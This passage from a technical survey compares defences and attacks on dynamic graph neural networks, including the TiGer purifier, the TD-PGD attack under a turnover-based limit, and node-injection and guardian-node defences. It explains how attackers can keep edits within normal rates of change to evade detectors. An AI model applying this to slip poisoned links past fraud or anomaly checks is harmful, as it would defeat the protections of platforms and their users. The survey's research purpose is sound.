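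## TiGer: scoring new edges against long-term and short-term patterns

T-SHIELD evaluates single interactions in an event stream. For snapshot graphs, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed *TiGer*, which compares each new edge with its endpoints' history and current neighbours. They call it the first purification method for time-evolving graphs, but that can only be true for snapshots, because T-SHIELD, which shares the co-author Kijung Shin, came out a year earlier.

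The two defences also address different problems. Jo and colleagues are concerned with noise from spam accounts and mistaken users, not attacks. Their experiments don't include an attacker who chooses edges for the damage they do, so they provide only limited evidence of how well their defence would work against one.

### One time step

TiGer handles graphs that only grow. A node or edge that appears at one step stays in every later snapshot, as a citation does. Let G̃(t−1) be the graph purified so far and ΔG(t) the nodes and edges that arrive at step t. TiGer then does the following:

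1. Add all the arrivals to the purified graph: Ĝ(t) = G̃(t−1) ∪ ΔG(t).
2. Give each new edge a purification score between 0 and 1.
3. Delete the K new edges with the lowest scores. What remains is G̃(t).

TiGer keeps older edges without rechecking them, on the assumption that earlier steps have already purified them. This saves a lot of computation, and the amount needed per step grows only linearly with the number of nodes and edges. The first snapshot has no predecessor, so TiGer accepts all of it, including any noise.

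The purification score is a weighted sum of three sub-scores.

### Attention over a node's past

For the first sub-score, a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type of graph neural network, computes a vector hᵢ(t) for every node i in Ĝ(t). TiGer also keeps the vectors from all earlier steps since the node first appeared. Self-attention merges them into one:

zᵢ(t) = Σ_τ αᵢ(τ) · W_V hᵢ(τ), where αᵢ(τ) is proportional to exp( (W_Q hᵢ(t))ᵀ (W_K hᵢ(τ)) )

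The sum runs over the current step and all past ones, W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices, and the weights αᵢ(τ) add up to 1. A past step gets a large weight if the node's vector at that step is similar to its current one by a learned measure. Suppose an author returns to a field she left five steps ago, and the exponents are 1.0 for the current step, 0.5 for the previous one and 2.0 for the old one. The weights are then 0.23, 0.14 and 0.63, so the old vector counts most, whereas a model that favours recent steps would give it less weight than the other two.

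The long-term sub-score of an edge is

S_L = σ( zᵢᵀ W_L zⱼ + b_L )

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The learned matrix W_L is symmetric, so the order of the endpoints makes no difference.

A new node has no history, so TiGer's attention for that node runs over a single vector. This affects nearly every new edge in a citation network, because a paper's references arrive with the paper, and only the cited paper has a history that TiGer can use. Three of the five test datasets are citation networks.

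### Comparing a new neighbour with the others

The second sub-score comes from a different GCN, one trained at the previous step to predict the nodes' classes (a paper's field, say). TiGer runs it on the current graph and obtains a latent vector lᵢ for each node. It compares these vectors by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 if they are identical. For a new edge between i and j, TiGer computes the divergence between i and each of its neighbours, takes the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and asks how unusual j is among them:

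Zᵢ = | KL(lᵢ, lⱼ) − μᵢ | / σᵢ

It does the same from j's side, and the sub-score is S_S = −(Zᵢ + Zⱼ)/2.

If a student has four friends at divergences of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.035. A new friend at 0.30 gives Z = 4.2, a strong sign of noise. A new friend at 0.00, practically identical to the student, also gives Z = 4.2, because the formula uses the absolute difference and so penalises any departure from the usual distance, even an unusually close match.

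Small neighbourhoods are a further weakness. The algorithm takes the neighbours from the unpurified graph, which seems to include the new edge. If so, the new friend at 0.30 raises the mean and the standard deviation, and the student's Z falls from 4.2 to 1.8. With five neighbours, including the new one, Z can never exceed 2. With one neighbour, the standard deviation is zero and Z is undefined. Jo and colleagues do not explain how TiGer handles that case, which must be common in a network like Aminer, with fewer than three edges per node.

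Although TiGer calls this the short-term module, it compares neighbours with each other at a single moment, whereas T-SHIELD's smoothness penalty compares a node with its own previous embedding. The recent past affects TiGer's comparison only through the classifier's weights, which date from step t−1.

### Weighting the scores and training without noise labels

The third sub-score, S_P, measures structural proximity. On four of the datasets it is the Adamic–Adar index, which counts the neighbours two nodes share and gives less weight to those with many connections. On the fifth, Patent, it is a low-rank SVD score. Jo and colleagues added proximity to help in the early steps, when TiGer has little history to learn from. They give no rule for choosing between the two measures, even though Adamic–Adar, used alone as a filter, removes 31% of the noise on Patent at the last step, compared with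 80% for SVD.

To set the weights, TiGer takes the mean and the maximum of the two endpoints' vectors, element by element, and passes them through a small neural network. One such network produces a number a_L for the long-term module, another produces a_S for the short-term one, and proximity gets a constant w_p that is the same for every edge. A softmax turns the three numbers into weights that sum to 1:

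S = α_L S_L + α_S S_S + α_P S_P, with (α_L, α_S, α_P) = softmax(a_L, a_S, w_p)

Before the addition, TiGer rescales S_S and S_P to run from 0 to 1.

The search range for w_p was 1, 5, 10 and 20, which give very different weights after the softmax. With a_L = 1 and a_S = 0, proximity gets a weight of 0.42 at w_p = 1 and 0.98 at w_p = 5. At 10 or 20, the method is effectively a plain proximity filter unless the two networks learn to output numbers similar in size to w_p.

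TiGer has no examples of noise to learn from, so it makes its own labels. Every edge in the unpurified graph is a positive example, and an equal number of random unlinked pairs are negative ones. Some of the positives are noise. TiGer therefore ranks the positives by their current purification score and keeps only the top share β for training, with β chosen from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If these values are fractions, as seems likely, the method learns from at most 30% of the edges. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, averaged separately over the two groups:

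L = − mean over kept positives of log S − mean over negatives of log(1 − S)

This resembles T-SHIELD's rising threshold and has the same feedback loop. TiGer excludes many more edges from training than the noise would require, since more than three quarters of the edges are genuine even at a noise rate of 30%. That should keep most noise out of training, but it should also narrow the range of genuine edges the model learns from.

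### Results on five networks with random noise

Jo and colleagues divided each of five datasets into steps with equal numbers of new edges. At each step they added noise edges between randomly chosen pairs of unlinked nodes from different classes, with 30% as many noise edges as new genuine ones. They made ten noisy versions of each dataset and gave every method the true number of noise edges, K.

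The paper compares TiGer with six other filters. Adamic–Adar and Jaccard measure shared neighbours (Jaccard is not applied to features here), and SVD uses the whole graph. The team adapted GDC and Tiara, which normally add edges, to remove them. LEO is a learned edge scorer from the same research group. The table gives the share of noise removed at the last step.

| Dataset | What an edge records | Nodes | Edges | TiGer | Best rival | Gain in points |
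|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | friendship between students | 319 | 2,327 | 69.84% | 64.33% (Jaccard) | 5.5 |
| Aminer | citation | 3,111 | 7,995 | 78.28% | 73.40% (LEO) | 4.9 |
| Patent | citation between patents | 12,214 | 41,916 | 87.79% | 87.48% (LEO) | 0.3 |
| DBLP | co-authorship | 28,085 | 150,568 | 88.68% | 85.73% (Jaccard) | 3.0 |
| arXivAI | citation | 69,854 | 696,819 | 72.61% | 68.53% (Jaccard) | 4.1 |

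TiGer finds most of the noise, whereas deleting new edges at random would remove about 23% of it. TiGer came first at every step for which the paper gives figures, but its lead is modest. On three datasets the best alternative at the last step is Jaccard, which needs no training and ignores time, and on Patent its lead over LEO is smaller than the variation between noisy versions. The 10.2% gain in the abstract is relative. It comes from step 6 on School, where TiGer removed 66.57% of the noise and the runner-up 60.41%, a difference of 6.2 points.

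The School dataset has 2,327 friendships. About 233 new ones form per step, and the test adds 70 noise edges to them. TiGer deletes 70 edges, of which about 49 are noise, at a success rate of 69.84%. The other 21 are genuine friendships, 9% of those that formed in that step, and 21 noise edges remain. The noise share among the new edges drops from 23% to 9%. Because K, the number of deletions, equals the number of noise edges, TiGer deletes one genuine edge for every noise edge it misses, and precision and recall are always equal.

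It is not entirely clear whether the published rates refer to one step or to all steps so far. Jo and colleagues describe them as the proportion removed "at each time step", which suggests a single step. But on School, the rates vary less between noisy versions at step 10 than at step 2 for all seven methods, as would be expected if the later figures pooled more edges. The distinction hardly matters for the School example. If the figures are cumulative and the noise begins at step 2, the rate for the last two steps alone is about 72%. Under either reading, TiGer has missed roughly 190 noise edges by the end and deleted about as many genuine ones.

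#### Node classification

The second experiment tests whether purified graphs are more useful for classifying nodes. At each step the team trained a GCN on the purified graph, using 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and the rest for testing. Graphs purified by TiGer gave the highest accuracy in 23 of 25 combinations of dataset and step and the second-highest in the other two, both on Patent. At the last step, the gain over the next best method was 5.3% on School, 2.4% on arXivAI, 1.5% on Aminer and 0.4% on both Patent and DBLP.

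All of these comparisons are between purifiers. The results include no GCN trained on either the unpurified noisy graph or the original graph, so they don't show whether purification helped or how much of the damage it undid.

The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because the GCN whose accuracy measures success also supplies the latent vectors for the short-term module. Removing links between nodes that appear to belong to different classes makes classification easier for a GCN, even when the links are genuine, because neighbours then tend to share a class. This effect could account for part of the gain.

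#### Which module does the work

In the ablation, which covers only arXivAI, Jo and colleagues switched off the self-attention, the short-term module, or both:

| Version | Noise removed, step 2 | Noise removed, step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.73% | 68.29% |
| Short-term module only | 83.95% | 68.66% |
| Self-attention only | 84.33% | 71.95% |
| Both | 84.40% | 72.61% |

At step 2 the versions are nearly equal. By step 10 self-attention alone adds 3.7 points, the short-term module alone adds 0.4, and the two together add 4.3. The benefit of self-attention grows as history accumulates. Without it, TiGer is no better at the end than Jaccard, at 68.53%. On this network, then, most of the gain comes from using the nodes' history, and removing the short-term consistency check would make little difference.

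### Why random noise is an easy opponent

TiGer learns to separate existing edges from random unlinked pairs, and the noise in the test also consists of random unlinked pairs, except that they always join nodes from different classes. If School's nine classes were equal in size, 89% of random pairs would do so anyway. The training data therefore contain a close copy of the noise, though it is not labelled as noise. In Lee and colleagues' tests of T-SHIELD, the edges the model learned to reject were similarly close to those the attacker added, but the attacker at least had to respect the timing and activity of the network.

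TiGer's noise consists of random pairs, which resemble genuine edges in neither timing nor endpoints. In a citation network, a genuine new edge nearly always starts at a newly published paper. If papers arrive at a steady rate and the noise draws on all of them, a random pair at the last of ten steps joins two older papers 81% of the time (0.9²). Deleting new links between older papers might then catch more of the noise on arXivAI than TiGer's 72.61%, without any learning. Jo and colleagues did not try this baseline. It would not work against an attacker who attaches planted citations to new papers, and an attacker has every reason to do so. Pal and colleagues point out that edges planted under their constraints on timing and endpoints imitate natural behaviour in both respects.

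The class labels are another advantage that a real defender may lack. TiGer is self-supervised in the sense that it needs no labels for noise, but its short-term module relies on a classifier trained on the classes of a tenth of the nodes. Every noise edge joins two nodes of different classes, which such a classifier can help to detect. An attacker could remove that clue by linking nodes within a class. The ablation suggests that TiGer would lose little from this on arXivAI, where the short-term module contributes less than a point. But the other sub-scores could also become less reliable, since two nodes in the same class are more likely to share neighbours and have similar histories.

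### Knowing how many edges to remove

Jo and colleagues gave every method the true value of K to make the comparison fair. This is fair for ranking the methods, but it gives an optimistic estimate of their performance in practice, where a defender does not know K.

On School, suppose the defender deletes 70 new edges at every step because an earlier attack was that large. If the attack stops, all 70 deletions are genuine friendships, or 30% of the network's growth. If the attack doubles to 140 edges, at least 70 of them remain even with a perfect ranking. If the defender deletes only 35, TiGer can remove at most half of the original 70. An attacker could also exploit the fixed count by saving up its edits and adding them all in one step, which tests with noise held at 30% don't cover.

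A threshold on the score, as in T-SHIELD, would let the number of deletions vary with the data, but TiGer's scores are poorly suited to one. If S_S and S_P are rescaled within each step, the least consistent new edge always gets 0 and the most consistent always gets 1, even when there is no attack. A score of 0.2 would then mean different things in a month with an attack and a month without one. Users would have to estimate K by other means, and the experiments do not show how much an error in that estimate would harm performance.

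### Edges that TiGer never looks at again

TiGer scores each edge only once, in the time step when it arrives. A noise edge that survives that step stays in the trusted graph permanently. It then affects the GCN's vectors, becomes part of the neighbourhoods that define normal divergence, and can raise the proximity of later noise edges by giving two unrelated nodes a common neighbour. It is also a candidate positive example in all later training. TiGer also never restores a genuine edge it has deleted, even if that edge would look normal in a later step.

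One could run the purifier again on its own output. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) does this for static graphs, using a model f that repeatedly refines the whole graph. Its convergence proof assumes that f leaves the clean graph unchanged and shrinks distances near it by a factor L below 1. With L = 0.5, three passes would leave an eighth of the original error. These strong assumptions describe a model trained optimally over a large range of perturbations, and a defender against poisoning has no clean graph on which to check them. Repeated purification still suits TiGer's problem, since later snapshots contain evidence about earlier edges.

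Reweighting old edges is a milder option. Chu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Spatiotemporal Augmentation for Improving Dynamic Graph Learning*, worry that models that rely on recent edges learn noise. They use wavelet coefficients to track how quickly each node's position in the graph changes, and lower the weights of edges around nodes where noise seems likely. The procedure does not single out the newest edges.

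TiGer does not model deletion, and like other filters it cannot score an edge that has been deleted. The attack in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* deletes edges whose plausibility scores from its surrogate model are above the 85th percentile. TiGer also assumes that edges persist, which makes it a poor fit for networks where links end. For example, a friendship that ended in step 3 still counts towards a student's neighbourhood in step 10.

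### Denoisers that lower an edge's weight

Several other methods learn to trust some edges less without deleting them. TiGer's evaluation includes none of these, although some predate it. The nearest relative is a method for event streams by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RDGSL*. For an edge between u and v at time t, it computes a noise value with three parts:

N = g(zᵤ, zᵥ) + β Σₚ αₚ κ(t − tₚ) g(zₚ, zᵥ) + (1 − β) Σ_q α_q κ(t − t_q) g(z_q, zᵤ)

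Here g is the squared distance between two embeddings. The first term is the current distance between u and v. The second compares v with u's past partners p, and the third compares u with v's past partners q. The learned weights α and β set how much each node's history counts, and κ reduces the weight of older interactions. For example, a customer's payment to an unfamiliar shop gets a low noise value if the shop resembles ones the customer has used before.

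A separate network assigns each edge a weight w, and the edge's noise value N controls how strongly training pulls w towards 1. With the scale parameter set to 1, the pull on an edge with N = 3 is about a fourteenth of the pull on an edge with N = 0. Random pairs pull the weights of edges that resemble them towards zero. The model uses w when it gathers information from neighbours, so a suspicious payment has a small influence, whereas TiGer would have either kept or removed it.

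Zhang and Xiong's team tested this on graphs in which they had added random fake edges and removed some real ones. Link-prediction accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | TGN, original | TGN, disturbed | RDGSL, original | RDGSL, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 89.5% | 80.1% | 89.3% | 85.1% |
| Reddit | 92.6% | 83.9% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| MOOC | 81.8% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 80.0% |

The columns for the original graphs show that RDGSL does about as well as TGN on undisturbed data. These results are valuable because neither T-SHIELD nor TiGer comes with such a test. They suggest that lowering weights may reduce performance less than deleting edges when there is no attack, although RDGSL's accuracy figures can't be compared directly with T-SHIELD's MRR results.

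RDGSL's advantage did not carry over to another team's experiments. In *DG-Mamba* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), RDGSL scored below DySAT on all three datasets, both on clean data and after one of five edge types was removed. Those tests used snapshots, which are not a natural fit for RDGSL, and involved missing edges instead of fake ones. They are still a reason not to assume that RDGSL's results on random noise hold generally.

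Other work also usually tests with random noise. *Sequence Diffusion Model for Temporal Link Prediction in Continuous-Time Dynamic Graph* (2026) adds 10% to 60% random edges at evaluation. At 60%, its diffusion model beats CRAFT, another link predictor, by 4.9% on YouTube and 7.9% on GoogleLocal.

Two denoisers for snapshots have faced edits that an algorithm chose to do damage. The first is DGIB, which Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Graph Information Bottleneck*, based on a trade-off from information theory. Its objective is to minimise

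−I(Y; Z) + β · I(D; Z)

where D is the observed history, Y the links to predict and Z the model's representation, and I measures how much one tells about the other. The first term rewards information that helps with prediction. The second charges for everything else Z retains from the history, and noise should be among the first things to go. Applying this to each snapshot separately did not work well, because the model became good at predicting the next snapshot during training and worse at the final one. The team therefore added a condition that all the snapshots' representations agree on what matters for the final prediction. On a dataset of student actions, average test AUC (the chance that a true link outranks a false one) rose from 86.56% to 88.39%.

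DG-Mamba, from largely the same team, learns weights for edges within snapshots and between successive ones. It regularises these weights with the sum of two terms, the entropy of the refined graph and β times its divergence from the observed graph. The first favours a simple structure, and the second keeps the result close to the data. After poisoning, however, the observed graph includes the planted edges, so the second term also favours keeping them.

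Yuan and colleagues ran their targeted test with Nettack, which alters the links or features of chosen nodes. The table gives link-prediction AUC on clean data and after three Nettack changes made before training. DySAT has no defence.

| Model | Collaborations, clean | Attacked | Yelp reviews, clean | Attacked | Student actions, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DySAT | 88.8% | 52.8% | 78.9% | 50.4% | 78.5% | 53.5% |
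| DGIB | 92.7% | 55.6% | 79.5% | 51.4% | 94.9% | 64.4% |
| DG-Mamba | 93.6% | 65.0% | 81.5% | 54.7% | 96.7% | 65.7% |

Random guessing would score 50%. DGIB starts higher than DySAT but loses almost the same proportion of its score on every dataset, for instance 40.0% against 40.6% on the collaboration network. DG-Mamba holds up clearly better on the collaboration network but hardly better on the other two, although its lead is larger with two changes than with three. The attacks target chosen nodes, so the drops look steeper than they would if the damage were spread over a whole network. Nettack used only a static graph attention network as its surrogate, so it did not exploit how either denoiser works.

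## Attacks kept within the graph's normal rate of change

Some attacks can be detected from their size alone. If about 50 links in a payment network normally appear or disappear each month and 500 do so in one month, an analyst can tell that something has happened without scoring individual edges. Traditional anomaly detectors for dynamic graphs work this way, measuring the distance between consecutive snapshots and raising an alarm when it passes a threshold. To avoid the alarm, an attacker has to keep the edits small relative to the graph's normal changes.

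*Temporal Dynamics-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models* (Sharma, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a formal limit on attacks against snapshot graphs.

### A limit tied to turnover

Let A(t) be the adjacency matrix at step t and A′(t) the attacker's version of it. The genuine turnover at step t is the number of entries that differ from the previous snapshot:

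dA(t) = ‖A(t) − A(t−1)‖₁

The temporal dynamics-aware perturbation (TDAP) constraint limits the attacker's edits to a fraction ε of this turnover:

‖A′(t) − A(t)‖₁ ≤ ε · dA(t) at every step t

Added and deleted links count equally toward the limit. The first snapshot has no predecessor, so it gets a separate limit, which the experiments set to the smallest limit for any later snapshot. A workshop version, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, called the same idea Time-Aware Perturbation. T-SPEAR's timing constraint has a similar purpose for event streams.

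Suppose an attacker wants to make 40 edits in a network with one busy month and one quiet month, and leaves the month before each of them alone:

| | Busy month | Quiet month |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine changes | 1,000 | 50 |
| Changes after 40 edits | 1,040 (up 4%) | 90 (up 80%) |
| Edits allowed at ε = 0.1 | 100 | 5 |

In the busy month, 40 edits fall within ordinary fluctuations, but in the quiet month they raise the number of changes from 50 to 90. If the only limit were 105 edits across both months, the attacker could make them all in the quiet month, which would then show 155 changes.

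Sharma and colleagues prove that the constraint keeps the average change per step within bounds that depend on ε. Their upper bound includes a term equal to twice the average number of edges in a snapshot, which makes it too loose to rule out much. The triangle inequality gives a tighter one:

dA′(t) ≤ (1 + ε) · dA(t) + ε · dA(t−1)

With steady turnover, the observed change therefore rises by at most a factor of 1 + 2ε, or 20% at ε = 0.1.

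The last term matters when turnover is uneven, because the constraint limits how many edits a snapshot contains, regardless of when the attacker made them. Suppose the attacker makes all 100 permitted edits in the busy month, and the quiet month comes next. Only 5 edits may remain in the quiet month, so the attacker has to undo at least 95. Unless these reversals coincide with genuine changes, the quiet month shows at least 145 changes instead of 50. An attack can satisfy the constraint and still cause a spike one step late. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only averages over time. To avoid the spike, a careful attacker would make fewer edits in the busy month.

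### How TD-PGD chooses its edits

In the experiments, an attacker who knows the trained model completely (a "white-box" setting) carries out evasion attacks on past snapshots. The attacker tries to make the model wrong about one chosen link or node at the final step, and can change only edges that touch the target.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Time-aware Gradient Attack on Dynamic Network Link Prediction*, had already shown that a few edits to past snapshots can hide a link from a predictor. Their method is greedy. It uses gradients to estimate how much each flip (adding a missing link or deleting an existing one) would change the prediction, and it selects flips one at a time. Sharma and colleagues' method, TD-PGD, optimises all the flips together by projected gradient descent:

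1. Give every possible flip at every step a value between 0 and 1, starting from 1.
2. Apply the flips in proportion to these values and adjust the values to increase the model's error.
3. At each step where the values add up to more than the allowance, subtract the same amount from all of them, setting any negative results to zero, until they fit.
4. After 50 rounds, treat the values as probabilities, draw several sets of whole flips and keep the most damaging set that respects the limit.

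For example, if four flips have values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 and the allowance is one edit, the third operation subtracts about 0.33 from each and sets any negative result to 0, leaving 0.57, 0.37, 0.07 and 0. On the largest dataset, TD-PGD took about half as long per target as the greedy attack.

### Damage and detection

Sharma and colleagues tested link prediction on Radoslaw (emails among 167 people, in three-week snapshots), UCI (the student message log, in two-week snapshots) and Reddit (hyperlinks between 35,000 communities, in two-month snapshots). The victim models were DySAT, EvolveGCN and GC-LSTM. The last two combine a GCN with a recurrent network. EvolveGCN updates the GCN's weights from one snapshot to the next, and GC-LSTM builds the graph convolution into the recurrent unit. The team attacked three sets of 100 true and 100 false links, one link at a time.

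The table shows the results at ε = 0.5. The last column gives the smallest ε at which a statistical test could distinguish the attacked sequence from the original.

| Dataset | Model | Clean AUC | Relative drop | Distinguishable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radoslaw | DySAT | 0.74 | 47% | never |
| Radoslaw | EvolveGCN | 0.74 | 92% | ε = 0.2 |
| Radoslaw | GC-LSTM | 0.81 | 53% | ε = 0.3 |
| UCI | DySAT | 0.95 | 4% | never |
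| UCI | EvolveGCN | 0.87 | 96% | ε = 0.3 |
| UCI | GC-LSTM | 0.97 | 16% | ε = 0.2 |
| Reddit | DySAT | 0.95 | 23% | never |
| Reddit | EvolveGCN | 0.94 | 79% | ε = 0.3 |
| Reddit | GC-LSTM | 0.94 | 16% | ε = 0.6 |

A 92% drop from 0.74 leaves an AUC of about 0.06, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the model ranks a false link above a true one in about 94% of pairs. In every combination of model and dataset except GC-LSTM on Reddit, TD-PGD did more damage than the greedy attack, random flips and flips around high-degree nodes, up to four times as much.

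The statistical test follows DynGem, a method that looks for unusually large changes in the nodes' embeddings between consecutive snapshots. Sharma and colleagues compared these changes before and after the attack and concluded that it evades this kind of detector, because the difference was significant in only 40 of 117 cases. However, many of these cases have a small ε. At ε = 0.5, the test finds a difference in five of the nine combinations, including all three with EvolveGCN, where the attack does the most damage.

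DySAT on Radoslaw is the more worrying case. The attack pushes its AUC below chance, yet the test finds no difference at any ε up to 0.9, even with a clean sequence for comparison, which a real defender would not have. However, the test compares only averages, and a detector could use more information.

Another test was modelled on NetWalk, which clusters edges by their embeddings and flags those far from every cluster. It covered Radoslaw and UCI and found significant differences in only five cases, four of them with EvolveGCN on Radoslaw. For EvolveGCN on UCI, the published results stop at ε = 0.1. This test comes closest to judging individual edges, but it measures distance from five clusters and does not predict which edges should appear next. Sharma and colleagues also warn that their constraint may not fool detectors that use interaction frequency.

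The constraint protects nodes with few links. On DBLP-5, a co-authorship network, TD-PGD lowered EvolveGCN's accuracy by 30% for the best-connected authors, while the other attacks lowered it by 5%. For randomly chosen authors, no attack on the links lowered the accuracy of EvolveGCN or DySAT by more than 5%. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the authors' small number of links, about ten over ten steps, which allows the attacker very few changes. That explanation implies that they calculated the limit from the changes around each target, so a detector that counts changes at each node would also have little to detect. Attacking the authors' numerical features instead of their links, under the same limit, lowered accuracy by about 30% on all three models, and an edge filter can't detect those changes.

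An attacker on a live system cannot edit past snapshots, so an online version of TD-PGD commits to its edits at each step without seeing later snapshots. It did almost as much damage as the original TD-PGD on UCI with EvolveGCN, but did poorly on Radoslaw with DySAT and on Reddit with GC-LSTM. The online version still needs full access to the model. *Practicable Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* removes that requirement by using reinforcement learning to train an agent with a limited number of queries and edits.

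*Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* (Budi and Amagasa, 2026) compared TD-PGD with a variant called TIDGA on the same three link-prediction datasets, using poisoning attacks with fixed total budgets of 5 to 50 edits but no limit per step. With 50 edits on Radoslaw, TD-PGD lowered EvolveGCN's AUC by about 54% and TIDGA by 60%. TIDGA is designed to favour early snapshots, but on Reddit it still put 51% of its edits into the 18th of 20 snapshots because the gradients were much stronger there. Simply counting changes per snapshot could well reveal such a concentration, so a per-step limit forces the attacker to give up some of the most damaging edits.

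### Adversarial training

Another response is to make the model less sensitive to the edits without trying to find them. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Discrete Time Dynamic Graphs* (2024) argues that defence is difficult because the perturbations may be hidden within the graph's natural evolution. The paper develops an attack on the graph's natural dynamics that uses "gradient dynamics". A gradient measures how much a small change to a link would affect the model's error. The same link can have a large effect in one snapshot and almost none in another, so an attacker who follows the gradients over time can choose when to make an edit as well as where.

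The defence combines this attack with adversarial training, which Jin and colleagues classify separately from purification. In general form, adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over A′ in C of L(θ; A′) ]

where L is the model's error and C is the set of edits that the defender expects an attacker to make. In practice, the defender attacks the current model, trains it to give the right answers on the attacked graph, and repeats. The simplest versions mentioned by Jin and colleagues drop edges at random, and stronger ones use projected gradient descent, as TD-PGD does.

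In the payment example, the bank would train its risk model on many versions of the network in which known fraudsters have acquired a few links to well-rated customers. The model should learn to give such links less weight. The defence removes no links, so the genuine ones stay in the network. If the training attacks also delete links, the model trains on networks with missing links too.

Adversarial training leaves the planted edges in the record, though, so any other model trained on it is still exposed. It also protects mainly against edits similar to those in C. If an attacker has already poisoned the data, every training version contains the planted edges, so the method suits evasion attacks better than poisoning.

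*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Discrete Time Dynamic Graphs* reports that, on two real-world datasets, the defended model did about as well as others on clean graphs and significantly better under "hand-crafted" attacks. This gain is limited evidence of general protection, because the model's training uses an idea from the paper's own attack.

### Fake accounts and guardian nodes

On an open platform, registering new accounts may be easier than changing the links of existing ones. In *Adversarial attacks against dynamic graph neural networks via node injection*, Jiang and Xia (2024) propose a method that adds malicious nodes to the graph. It selects when to attack, uses structurally fragile edges to find target nodes, links the malicious nodes to them and then optimises the malicious nodes' features. On datasets from four fields, adding 1% more nodes lowered the MRR of link prediction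 by 14.3% and the accuracy of node classification by 8.7%.

Injected accounts can also hide in normal turnover. If a network normally gains 5% new accounts per month, injecting another 1% raises the number of arrivals by a fifth, which corresponds to ε = 0.2 for nodes instead of edges. Injected accounts are a particular problem for a purifier that relies on an account's history, since neither a fake account nor an honest newcomer has any when it arrives.

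Li, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, argue that existing purifiers are badly suited to such attackers because they rely on known attack patterns, such as links between dissimilar nodes or a rise in the rank of the adjacency matrix, while an attacker on a dynamic graph can switch strategies between steps. In their defence, ADGNN, the platform adds its own fake accounts, called guardian nodes, before the attack and designs their links and features with two aims.

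ADGNN is designed partly to mislead the attacker. It estimates which labelled nodes most influence predictions about the accounts it protects, and uses guardians to disturb those nodes. A model that the attacker trains on this graph should then make poor predictions and lead to poor edits. ADGNN also supports the accounts that are easiest to attack, which have few neighbours and a small gap between the scores of the two most likely classes. For example, an account with two neighbours and scores of 0.55 for "honest" and 0.45 for "fraudulent" needs more support than one with thirty neighbours and scores of 0.95 and 0.05. Accuracy on two datasets was highest when ADGNN did both.

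The platform excludes the guardians when it trains its own classifier, so the attacker plans against a different graph from the one the classifier learns from.

ADGNN doesn't need a list of suspicious edge patterns, but it relies on the attacker using a model of the graph to choose edits and treating guardians as ordinary accounts. Li and colleagues say that their attackers have access to all of the platform's information, but the three attacks they ran are existing methods that weren't designed to look for guardians. An attacker who could identify guardians would ignore them.

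In the main experiments, the attacker and the platform could each add nodes equal to 1% of the network. The table gives classification accuracy under PRBCD, one of the attacks. RoLAND is an undefended model for dynamic graphs, and GNAT is a recent purifier.

| Defence | Cora (citations) | DBLP (citations) | Yelp (users) | Products (purchases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoLAND) | 77.2% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 23.1% |
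| Jaccard filter | 79.0% | 55.4% | 51.2% | 23.4% |
| GNAT | 82.8% | 56.5% | 52.2% | 23.7% |
| ADGNN | 83.3% | 58.1% | 53.1% | 23.8% |
| ADGNN and Jaccard | 83.6% | 58.9% | 53.2% | 24.0% |
| ADGNN and GNAT | 84.1% | 59.2% | 53.3% | 23.9% |

Across all three attacks and four datasets, ADGNN scored higher than every purifier in 11 of 12 cases, but its lead was usually less than a point and smaller than the variation between runs. The largest lead was on DBLP under the TDGIA attack, at 59.3% against GNAT's 56.0%. The comparison omits accuracy without an attack, so it doesn't show how much of the damage ADGNN prevented.

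In the table, adding a purifier to ADGNN never lowered accuracy and raised it by at most 1.1 points, so the two approaches are compatible. If the purifier learns from history, the platform would first have to remove the guardians' links from that history. Those links are engineered too, and the purifier might otherwise learn to treat them as normal.

### What a purifier would have to judge

If an attacker respects the rate-of-change constraint and avoids the late spike, the number of changes is weak evidence of an attack. The defender has to work out which of the changed edges don't belong. The busy month above has 1,000 genuine changes and up to 100 planted ones. Suppose all of them are additions and a filter finds half of the planted edges. For at least half of its deletions to be correct, it can flag at most 50 genuine edges, or 5%. By the rough estimate given earlier for Wikipedia, the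 dataset where T-SHIELD works best, it would delete about 6% of genuine edges at that recall, so its precision here would be about 45%.

T-SHIELD and TiGer are designed to make this kind of judgement, but none of these experiments includes them or any other purifier that learns a network's normal evolution. Sharma and colleagues tested anomaly detectors, which raise alarms but do not repair the graph, and their paper came out before either defence. Li and colleagues combined a dynamic model with purifiers designed for static graphs, and Budi and Amagasa tested no defence. The T-SHIELD and TiGer papers also do not test their methods against TD-PGD.

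A temporal purifier might do well against TD-PGD. The constraint limits the number of edits but does not require a planted edge to be plausible, and TD-PGD selects flips only for the damage they do. If the attack links an employee to a colleague with whom she shares no contacts, a link predictor could give that edge a low score even in the busiest month.

Some of the flips may also be deletions, which leave no edge for a purifier to score. TD-PGD can edit the first snapshot too, which TiGer accepts without checking. Because the attacker adjusts the number of edits to each month's turnover, a purifier that always deletes the same number of edges would remove too few in busy months and too many in quiet ones.

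## LoReTTA: a case where filtering made the damage worse

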